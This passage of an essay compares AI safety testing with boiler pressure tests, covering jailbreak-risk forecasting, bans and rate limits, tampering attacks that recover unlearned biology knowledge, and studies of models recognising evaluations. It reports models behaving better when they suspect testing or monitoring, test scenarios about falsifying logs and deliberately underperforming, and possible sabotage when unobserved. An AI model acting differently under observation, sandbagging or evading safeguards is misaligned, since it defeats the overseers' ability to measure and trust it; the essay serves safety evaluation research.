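The score rises with p. Jones and colleagues then plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score. In the upper tail, the points should lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests expected in service. They expect a line because of extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one called Gumbel, which has a straight tail on this plot.

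If the line holds, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor every time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

| Number of requests | Power of ten | Chance that the worst request works |
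|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Each of the first 1,000 requests would be unlikely to succeed if sent once, so an ordinary test would probably show no failures. According to the forecast, a million requests should include one that succeeds about once in every fifteen tries.

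To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results from much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

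Across all settings for this task, the tail method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the tail method. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they could lead a developer to release a model that it should hold back.

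The tail method was better at forecasting how many requests would exceed a given probability. With 1,000 test requests, it was typically wrong by a factor of about 6, while the bell curve was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues asked how often Claude 3.5 Haiku would give useful instructions in any wording. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

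They also tried the method on a model's own choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, of the kind a business might use to set up an assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. When no instruction in the test sample made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. A model may behave differently when doing real work than when choosing between two options.

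A factor of ten is a large error for a boiler inspector, but it is small compared with the uncertainty left by a plain count of failures. The more serious limit is the assumption that requests in service come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their requests after seeing the model's answers. Someone who invents a better kind of attack is no longer drawing from the test distribution, so the fitted line may not apply. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unusual sample can tilt it.

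In their largest forecasts, Jones and colleagues extrapolated to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Going from 10,000 trials to 10 million uses would be an extrapolation of the same size, but going to a billion would be 100 times larger. They expect the method to extend that far, though running billions of test requests to check would be difficult. They suggest continuing to measure the highest probabilities after release, so that the forecast improves as real requests come in.

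### Limits on access

A developer that hosts its own model can limit what each user does with it. A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time, and a ban closes the account. Both do part of the job of a safety valve by limiting how much effort an attacker can apply.

Limiting an attacker's attempts can greatly reduce his overall chance of success when each attempt is unlikely to work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. Suppose each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals. Ten attempts would give him a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. If OpenAI banned him after three, his chance would be 23 per cent.

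Refusals are only one of Astra's safeguards. OpenAI also uses classifiers, which are separate programs that look for harmful requests and answers, and it searches past conversations for signs of misuse. It has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so that it can restrict them more without making the model less useful to everyone else.

Unlike a safety valve, a ban works only if a person or a classifier recognises the misuse, so an attack that deceives the classifier may also avoid the ban. A rate limit is more like a valve because it only requires counting requests, but an attacker can multiply his allowance by opening more accounts. Developers therefore often combine these limits with identity checks.

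Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could include bans in its measurements. Red-team testers learn when they would have been banned and receive a time penalty, because actually banning their accounts would leave them less time to find weaknesses. A second team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a new account takes 8 hours and a tester would have been banned five times during 20 hours of work, the developer records 60 hours.

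The main result is a curve for each tester showing how many harmful requests he got answered and how much time he spent evading safeguards. The testers should be more skilled on average than the people they stand in for, and have at least the same resources. Clymer and colleagues have in mind novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer then adds the evasion time to the time the harmful project would take anyway:

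time with safeguards = time with an unprotected model + time spent evading safeguards

Suppose a novice needs answers to 200 requests and can use 10 answers a day. With an unprotected model, he would finish in 20 days. If evading the safeguards for all 200 requests adds 60 days, he needs 80. Of 100 people who begin, perhaps 40 would persist for 20 days but only 5 for 80. The safeguards would then reduce the number who get all the answers from 40 to 5, even though a patient attacker can still defeat them. To estimate the risk the AI adds, the developer multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the expected damage, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI.

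The developer claims that breaking the safeguards takes more time than most attackers will spend, whereas a boiler test supports the claim that the vessel will hold. The developer's claim fails if a shared jailbreak cuts that time to almost nothing, so Clymer and colleagues don't rely on a single test before release. Their hypothetical developer keeps a red team working for as long as the model is in use, pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block attacks it has seen.

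If the estimated risk is about to exceed the chosen limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. People already working on a harmful project then make faster progress, but they still need time to finish. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit.

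The three-month figure comes from invented settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also recognise that a month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days or with only a few requests. For those threats, the safeguards would have to hold from the start, and the developer would again have to rely on the red team's failure to find a way past them.

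FAR.AI notes that someone refused by one company's model can take the same request to another. The stronger model's safeguards may have held as its test predicted, even if the attacker then gets the answer from a competitor's model for $58.

### What open weights remove

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them and run the model privately. The developer then has no accounts to ban and can't count requests or watch for misuse. A computer answering one request a second would get through 10 million in 116 days.

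Publishing a model's weights also exposes its other safeguards. According to the UK institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and users can switch off any monitoring programs supplied with it. The developer can't repair a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The plan by Clymer and colleagues allows a month for a response, but that wouldn't help because the developer can no longer restrict access.

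A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to assume that attackers can try as often and for as long as they like. Any protection would have to come from what the model is unable to do. The UK institute reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but it says it is unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice.

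## Testing a deliberately altered copy of the model

Anyone can change a model whose weights are public, so a developer who plans to publish them needs to know what an altered copy could do. Testing an altered copy may also be useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because a tester who can change the weights has more power than any user. If this tester can't draw out dangerous knowledge, users who can only write prompts probably can't either. Engineers reason in a similar way when they chill a steel part before a proof test. The argument depends on failure happening by the same mechanism in the test and in service, or at least on some assurance that any difference makes failure easier in the test.

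Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested deliberately altered copies of 65 models. They started from the engineering principle that a safety-critical system should face stresses at least as extreme as those expected in use, and gave the example of buildings designed to bear several times their intended load.

### Recovering knowledge that training had suppressed

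All 65 models began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight assistant from Meta. The researchers applied eight methods of unlearning, further training that aims to remove particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. They saved eight versions during training with each method and added one that another group had published. They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

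In five input attacks, researchers searched for wording that would raise the score when added to any question. Six tampering attacks changed the model instead. Two altered its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and one deleted its least important weights. The other three used fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. One used harmless encyclopedia text, and two used biology papers.

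A good unlearning method has to lower the biology score without making the model worse at everything else. Che and colleagues combined the two aims in one number:

unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original biology score − score from guessing)

The original model has an unlearning score of 0, and a perfect method would score 1. The best method, representation rerouting, cut the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and lowered general ability by only 0.01. Its unlearning score is therefore 0.43 ÷ 0.45, or 0.96.

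| Unlearning method | Biology score after unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
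| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

The other three methods ended between 64 and 67 per cent after tampering. Across all eight methods, the best input attack raised the score by 1 to 14 points, and the best tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47.

Fine-tuning on biology papers undid most of the unlearning. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the model's weights slightly, based on a batch of examples. Within 16 steps, Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 points from every unlearning method that had preserved the model's general ability, although their appendix also lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The papers didn't include the hazardous material, so they can hardly have taught the model the answers. Unlearning had probably hidden most of the knowledge without removing it.

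Tamper attack resistance was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's score by more than 10 points. But the model's conversation score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12 and its writing was often not fluent, so the resistance was of little practical use.

For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues then compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of them. Results were similar for nine models that differed mainly in how their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, but nine were too few to show whether the success of tampering reliably predicted the success of input attacks.

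### Whether the altered copy sets a limit on users

An attacker who can change the weights can also leave them alone and write prompts, so the best possible tampering attack is at least as strong as the best possible prompt. But testers run particular tampering attacks, which may be far from the best, and a user might find a prompt that beats all of them. When steel loses toughness, the critical crack size falls for every crack in it. No comparable law guarantees that a few steps of fine-tuning will draw out at least as much as any prompt could.

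The limit is therefore empirical, and it held less well when Che and colleagues tried a new input attack. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the attack and kept its details from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, which raised the number of exceptions from one to five. Neither count gives a failure rate for models in general, because all 65 are closely related to one original model. On that original, from which nothing had been removed, the best input attack reached 75 per cent and the best tampering attack reached 71 per cent.

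Evidence is mixed on whether tampering and prompts exploit the same weaknesses. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses. But the strongest pattern separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks, and the tampering attacks whose success best matched that of prompts were milder ones, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on encyclopedia text. Fine-tuning on biology papers, the attack used to set a limit on how well prompts could work, is therefore among the attacks least similar to prompts.

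Tampering tests still provide some information that prompts do not. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict a model's worst performance against prompts, and including tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The predictions did not carry over well to other subject matter. Success in recovering answers to WMDP-Bio was a poor predictor of the models' performance on a different biology test from the UK institute.

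A limit can also be too high to help with a decision. Suppose a developer will release a hosted model only if nobody can raise its biology score above 40 per cent. All eight unlearning methods pass when tested with the best input attack, but the only one that passes with the best tampering attack is the one that ruined the model's fluency. The two tests can also rank methods in opposite orders. Representation rerouting resists prompts better than random misdirection does (28 per cent against 34), but resists tampering worse (66 against 57). A developer who used the tampering test to choose between them would pick random misdirection, which would give users of a hosted model more of the dangerous knowledge.

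Fine-tuning can also make a model fail in ways that users of a hosted model could not reproduce. Fine-tuning on sixty-four harmless examples mainly restores knowledge already in the model, but fine-tuning on millions of words about dangerous biology can add new knowledge. The altered copy would then fail because of knowledge that the released model never had. Che and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms, and that it isn't yet clear how to turn evaluation results into practical recommendations.

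Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead researchers, interprets the widespread failures as a reason to build better safeguards. In an April 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, he argues that safety training mostly changes how a model behaves and leaves its harmful abilities in place. In his view, the published evidence shows that fine-tuning draws out such abilities at least as well as any other method, even when they are hidden behind a secret trigger. If so, a model that does not show a harmful ability after brief fine-tuning probably lacks it, which could form the basis of a safety case for a hosted model. For open-weight models, he claims only that a model may be no worse than what people can already get.

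His argument means that a pass would be valuable if a useful model ever achieved one. The limit would still be empirical, not guaranteed, and a failure would still be hard to interpret for a hosted model, much as a part that breaks in a cold proof test may have been sound.

### OpenAI's worst-case attacker

Altering the weights is part of normal use for an open-weight model, so a tampering test imitates what attackers will do. The test goes beyond operating limits only if the tester has more skill, data or computing power than the attackers will have.

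*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do this before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own most effective training methods to represent the most capable attackers.

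The researchers first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its general ability. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. Testing only the released version would have revealed none of this ability.

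The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. They compared the altered copy with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework expects a model to significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The altered copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

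The cybersecurity training, which used 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions, achieved little. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and in simulated computer networks all the models failed every task unless the testers gave them hints. The original model had never refused these requests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general faults such as poor time management. Repeated attempts helped more than the training did, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would bring the success rate on professional-level challenges to 75 per cent. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network might expose an attacker trying to stay hidden.

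OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The result contributed to the decision to release.

This test comes closest to a boiler inspection of all the stress tests described so far. The testers specified an attacker stronger than most, applied that attacker's methods and compared the outcome with a limit. However, Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case, partly because they used small training sets and simple tools. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training, though a determined attacker might.

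The test also ranked the models without measuring how far they were from the limit. If the altered gpt-oss is mostly below o3, and o3 is below High, then the altered gpt-oss is probably below High too. But High is defined in words, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help that lets them create known threats, so a test score can't show how far below it a model is.

As part of its case for release, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download. Gpt-oss was only slightly more capable in biology, although Wallace and colleagues probably underestimated the other models because they had not fine-tuned them. They warn that such comparisons can mislead over time, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach High without any single release looking like a large step.

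### Fine-tuning as a load

Testers can also measure how much fine-tuning a model withstands, in steps or in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes). Within one attack, the amount of fine-tuning is close to an ordered load, because if the dangerous knowledge has not appeared after 10,000 steps, it had probably not appeared after 1,000.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied the largest load of this kind they could find in comparable research. Their defence was to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data, then train several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, so that the models never learned the dangerous material. The stricter filter discarded any document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training set. The researchers saw no loss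 of ability outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. At the end, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. The researchers report that filtering outperformed earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, by more than a factor of ten. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting), but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

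Lightly filtering training data may not be enough. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that reduction.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, it would cost about $100, and an attacker could run it for ten times as long for $1,000. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend a million dollars, which at that price buys almost 10,000 times as much computing. Against that attacker, the proof ratio is about 0.0001. The comparison is rough because the two groups altered different models and used different training methods.

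O'Brien and colleagues suggest, however, that an attacker would find suitable text harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Nobody yet knows how the effort of gathering more dangerous material relates to the harm it would do in fine-tuning. If data is the main obstacle, a tester should probably measure the load in documents or expert hours.

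A model that withstands fine-tuning can still fail under another kind of attack. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking blocked this attack, but no defence they tested survived fine-tuning combined with a helpful abstract. A boiler can likewise pass a cold pressure test and then burst when heat adds to the stress. O'Brien and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on the worst case and expect other attacks to extract more.

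Several later papers show how much the step count depends on the attack. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with nine tampering attacks and found that current defences added after the main training largely failed. It also notes that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best ones last only several hundred.

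One reason for such gaps may be that some attacks are too weak to test anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the training method used to recover material that a model had unlearned. One method recovered nothing from any model, so withstanding it was no evidence of strength. A boiler would likewise pass a pressure test if the pump never raised the pressure. In the same experiments, a model could seem robust when the attacker had only harmless text, but return most of the unlearned material when the attacker also had examples of it.

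Changing how a model stores its weights can change how fast it learns without changing what it does. If a program multiplies two numbers, for example, doubling one and halving the other leaves the product the same, but a training step will then affect each number differently. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested a change of this kind with the models from *Deep Ignorance*. After the change, an attack of 293 steps worked more slowly on the unfiltered model than on a filtered one. So some of the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues attributed to missing knowledge may come from how the weights are stored. The finding applies only to those runs and that number of steps, and it does not show that filtering is useless.

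*DETER* (2026) uses a more informative measure because it continues to the point of failure. It counts how many tokens of biomedical text a model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. By this measure, filtering out the subject and also suppressing it during the main training made models much more resistant than filtering alone, with limited damage to other abilities. The count resembles a bursting pressure, so a developer could divide it by the amount of text an attacker might have. The result would apply only to the fine-tuning method the testers used.

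### Margins set by judgement

A measured margin is the distance between a test result and a limit. Sometimes a developer or regulator instead leaves an allowance, a distance they choose rather than measure, because the tests may have missed something.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to consider both. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Companies that sign it commit to specifying which risks they will accept and to deciding on that basis whether to develop or release a model.

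According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer must "quantify the safety margin" in the full assessment before release. The firm says the developer should account for gaps in the evaluations and the chance that someone will get round the safeguards. Both are reasons to allow for what the tests may have missed. On this description, the developer does not derive the margin from an overload test.

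A tampering test could help set the allowance. For the model with representation rerouting, the best prompt reached 28 per cent and the best tampering attack reached 66 per cent, so a cautious developer might allow the difference, 38 points, for prompts that nobody has found yet. An allowance that large would rule out almost every model in the study by Che and colleagues. A developer who chose a smaller one would need other evidence that future prompts will be much less effective than fine-tuning.

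Companies have also relied on caution when measurements could not settle a decision under their own frameworks. O'Brien and colleagues quote several examples from 2025. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach one of the company's critical levels within a few months. Each company left room for error by acting or giving a warning before it was sure that a model had reached the relevant threshold. In these statements, no company gave a ratio between a tested load and a permitted one.

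Boiler engineers also chose their ratios by judgement, but an inspector could then pump a boiler to the chosen multiple of its working pressure and see whether it held. A developer choosing an allowance for an AI model has no agreed scale for applying an equivalent load. OpenAI could state its attacker's budget, but not how many times larger it was than the budget a real attacker would need to bring gpt-oss up to High.

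## Whether a passed test still holds in service

Even an accurate test result describes strength only on the day of the test. Relying on it later assumes that strength stays the same or declines at a known rate. Boilers weaken, but inspectors can often measure how fast and calculate when to inspect them again.

Suppose a pressure vessel's wall is 0.375 inch thick, needs 0.25 inch to hold its pressure, and loses 0.005 inch a year to corrosion. It has 25 years left. According to EPCLand, an engineering website, the American inspection code API 510 sets the longest interval between inspections at half the vessel's remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter. This vessel would be due for inspection in ten years. If it were losing 0.01 inch a year, it would have 12.5 years left and be due in a little over six. With an interval of half the remaining life, the wall would still be thick enough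 at the next inspection even if the corrosion rate doubled.

Fatigue is harder to measure, but inspectors know from experience where to look for it. OSHA's *Section IV*, part of a manual from the US workplace safety agency, discusses cracks in deaerators, the vessels that remove gases from a boiler's feedwater. Most of the cracks appear to be caused by corrosion and repeated loading together, and they generally occur only in welds that were not heat-treated afterwards.

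A model's weights do not deteriorate with age as a boiler does, but a passed test may still not hold in service. Developers and users change the system around the weights, attackers learn new methods, and the model may behave differently in service than it did in the test.

### Changes to the system

Companies often fine-tune a model on their own material for a particular job. This can weaken its safeguards even if the material is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes how the safety of a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can collapse after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though the loss was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio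 LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusal in models that process sound, although they could still detect harm.

Later training does not always undo so much. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that were trained to be safe, then trained further to be helpful, and scored on 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The researchers expected the second round to destroy most of the safety gain, but 84 per cent of it survived. If safety training had raised a score from 40 to 90, for example, the score would have fallen back only to 82. Nobody was trying to make these agents misbehave, which may partly explain why the loss was smaller than in studies of refusal. A developer can't tell in advance how much of the safety gain will survive a new round of training, so a model needs a new test whenever its weights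 change.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Many agents store notes from earlier tasks and look them up later. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that stores one diabetic patient's treatment, then copies those details into a reply to another diabetic patient. No attacker is involved, and a test on the assistant's first day could not have revealed the problem because its memory was empty.

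To measure the effect, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built simulated offices and saved the assistant's memory after every 200 interactions. They gave the assistant the same 40 requests with each saved memory, without letting it store them, and repeated each request with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory.

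Violations generally became more common as memory grew. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, the violation rate reached about 30 to 50 per cent with designs that searched widely through old material. It often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent with a design that favoured recent material. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run. A random set of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the stored interactions mostly preserved the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

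The software that connects a model to its tools matters too. In a second experiment, agents carried out 20 programming jobs on computers that held passwords and other credentials. GPT-5.4 exposed credentials at a rate of 10 per cent on one platform and 30 per cent on another, equivalent to 2 and 6 of the 20 jobs. Twenty jobs are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a developer who tested GPT-5.4 only on the first platform would have had no warning of the higher rate on the second.

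An AI agent's memory is the closest counterpart to corrosion, because it builds up in service and its effect can be measured. But the rate varies with the model, the platform and the memory design, so a rate measured on one agent may not apply to another.

### Changes in the surroundings

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran an assistant on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, written as the company neared collapse. Violations increased even when the assistant had no memory. The assistant had not changed, but the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive.

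Attackers can change a model's surroundings much more suddenly. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took an expert hours to develop, the model's margin, measured by the effort an attack takes, almost disappears, although its weights haven't changed. Overloading a boiler's safety valve similarly raises the load without weakening the metal.

Suppose new attacks appeared at random, on average once every six months. The chance of no new attack would be 85 per cent over the next month, 61 per cent over three months and 37 per cent over six. A developer could decide how much risk to accept and use those figures to set a retest date. But the calculation is valid only if the rate is steady, and the real rate depends on how many people are searching for attacks and what methods they have, so a year with few new attacks doesn't show that the next will have few.

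### When the model recognises the test

The pressure a boiler can hold does not depend on whether an inspector is present, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it does, the test result does not apply to service, even on the day of the test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had come to recognise tests more often during part of its training. This part rewarded o3 for completing difficult tasks and came before any safety training. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI investigated the rise further in a March 2026 post. It had not trained o3 on alignment tests at this stage, so the model had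 not simply memorised them.

The tests give the model a reason to misbehave. In one, it records measurements that exceed a required threshold and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it learns that a high score on a set of questions will prevent its release, and the testers check whether it deliberately answers badly. They also ran a version in which a low score would prevent release. During training, o3 reasoned more and more about being in a test, but only in the version where a high score would prevent release.

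A model's answers don't fully show what it recognises. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real conversations using the activations of each of the six open-weight models they examined. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test. How test-like a prompt appeared in the activations barely predicted whether the answer would mention testing.

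Another method is to ask the model directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three companies' closed model families, the newest model did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports a similar finding by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

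More realistic tests are harder for a model to spot. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, copied the tools and instructions of a real programming assistant and ran everyday tasks in the simulation. Four leading models could hardly distinguish the results from records of real use, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The models were much better at telling them apart when the task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, partly because such a task is suspicious. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but warned that a model might attempt it only when confident that nobody would catch it.

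### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests affects their results only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and 2 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 5.6 per cent of tests. If it misclassifies 10 per cent of real situations as tests, users will see misbehaviour in 18.2 per cent of real situations, more than three times as often.

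Researchers can look for this effect by changing the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same, for example by removing the part of its written reasoning that mentions a test. The review *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning can reduce covert misbehaviour in tests, and that removing it can increase the misbehaviour.

Developers with access to the weights can instead suppress the signal in the model's activations that corresponds to suspecting a test. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, the developer's published report on its tests, describes modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be more willing to help real misusers than the ordinary tests suggested. Alternatively, suspecting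 a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test when real users attempt misuse.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that suppressing the evaluation-awareness signal again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with the signal suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did with its awareness intact. In that case, awareness affected the result but did not explain why the newer model behaved better.

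Telling the model that it is being tested is simpler. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) took a programming task that offered a chance to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The measurement covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

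Cues about monitoring can have a similar effect. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when the prompt suggested someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 percentage points in one model to about 50 in another.

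The most direct method is to compare a test with real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this for six OpenAI models, comparing a test of whether a model respects warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of OpenAI's programming assistant. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. The models mentioned being in a test in 57 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

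The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text. In the second case, they may have mistaken the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. Their result still shows that awareness of being tested can make a test understate performance as well as overstate it, so a developer can't correct for it by always subtracting a few points.

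Sometimes behaviour changes little in either direction. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 increasingly reasoned about oversight and rewards as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that adding the awareness signal at a single layer of three open-weight models had a negligible effect on behaviour. This is weak evidence that awareness has no effect, because changing behaviour may require stronger interventions across several layers.

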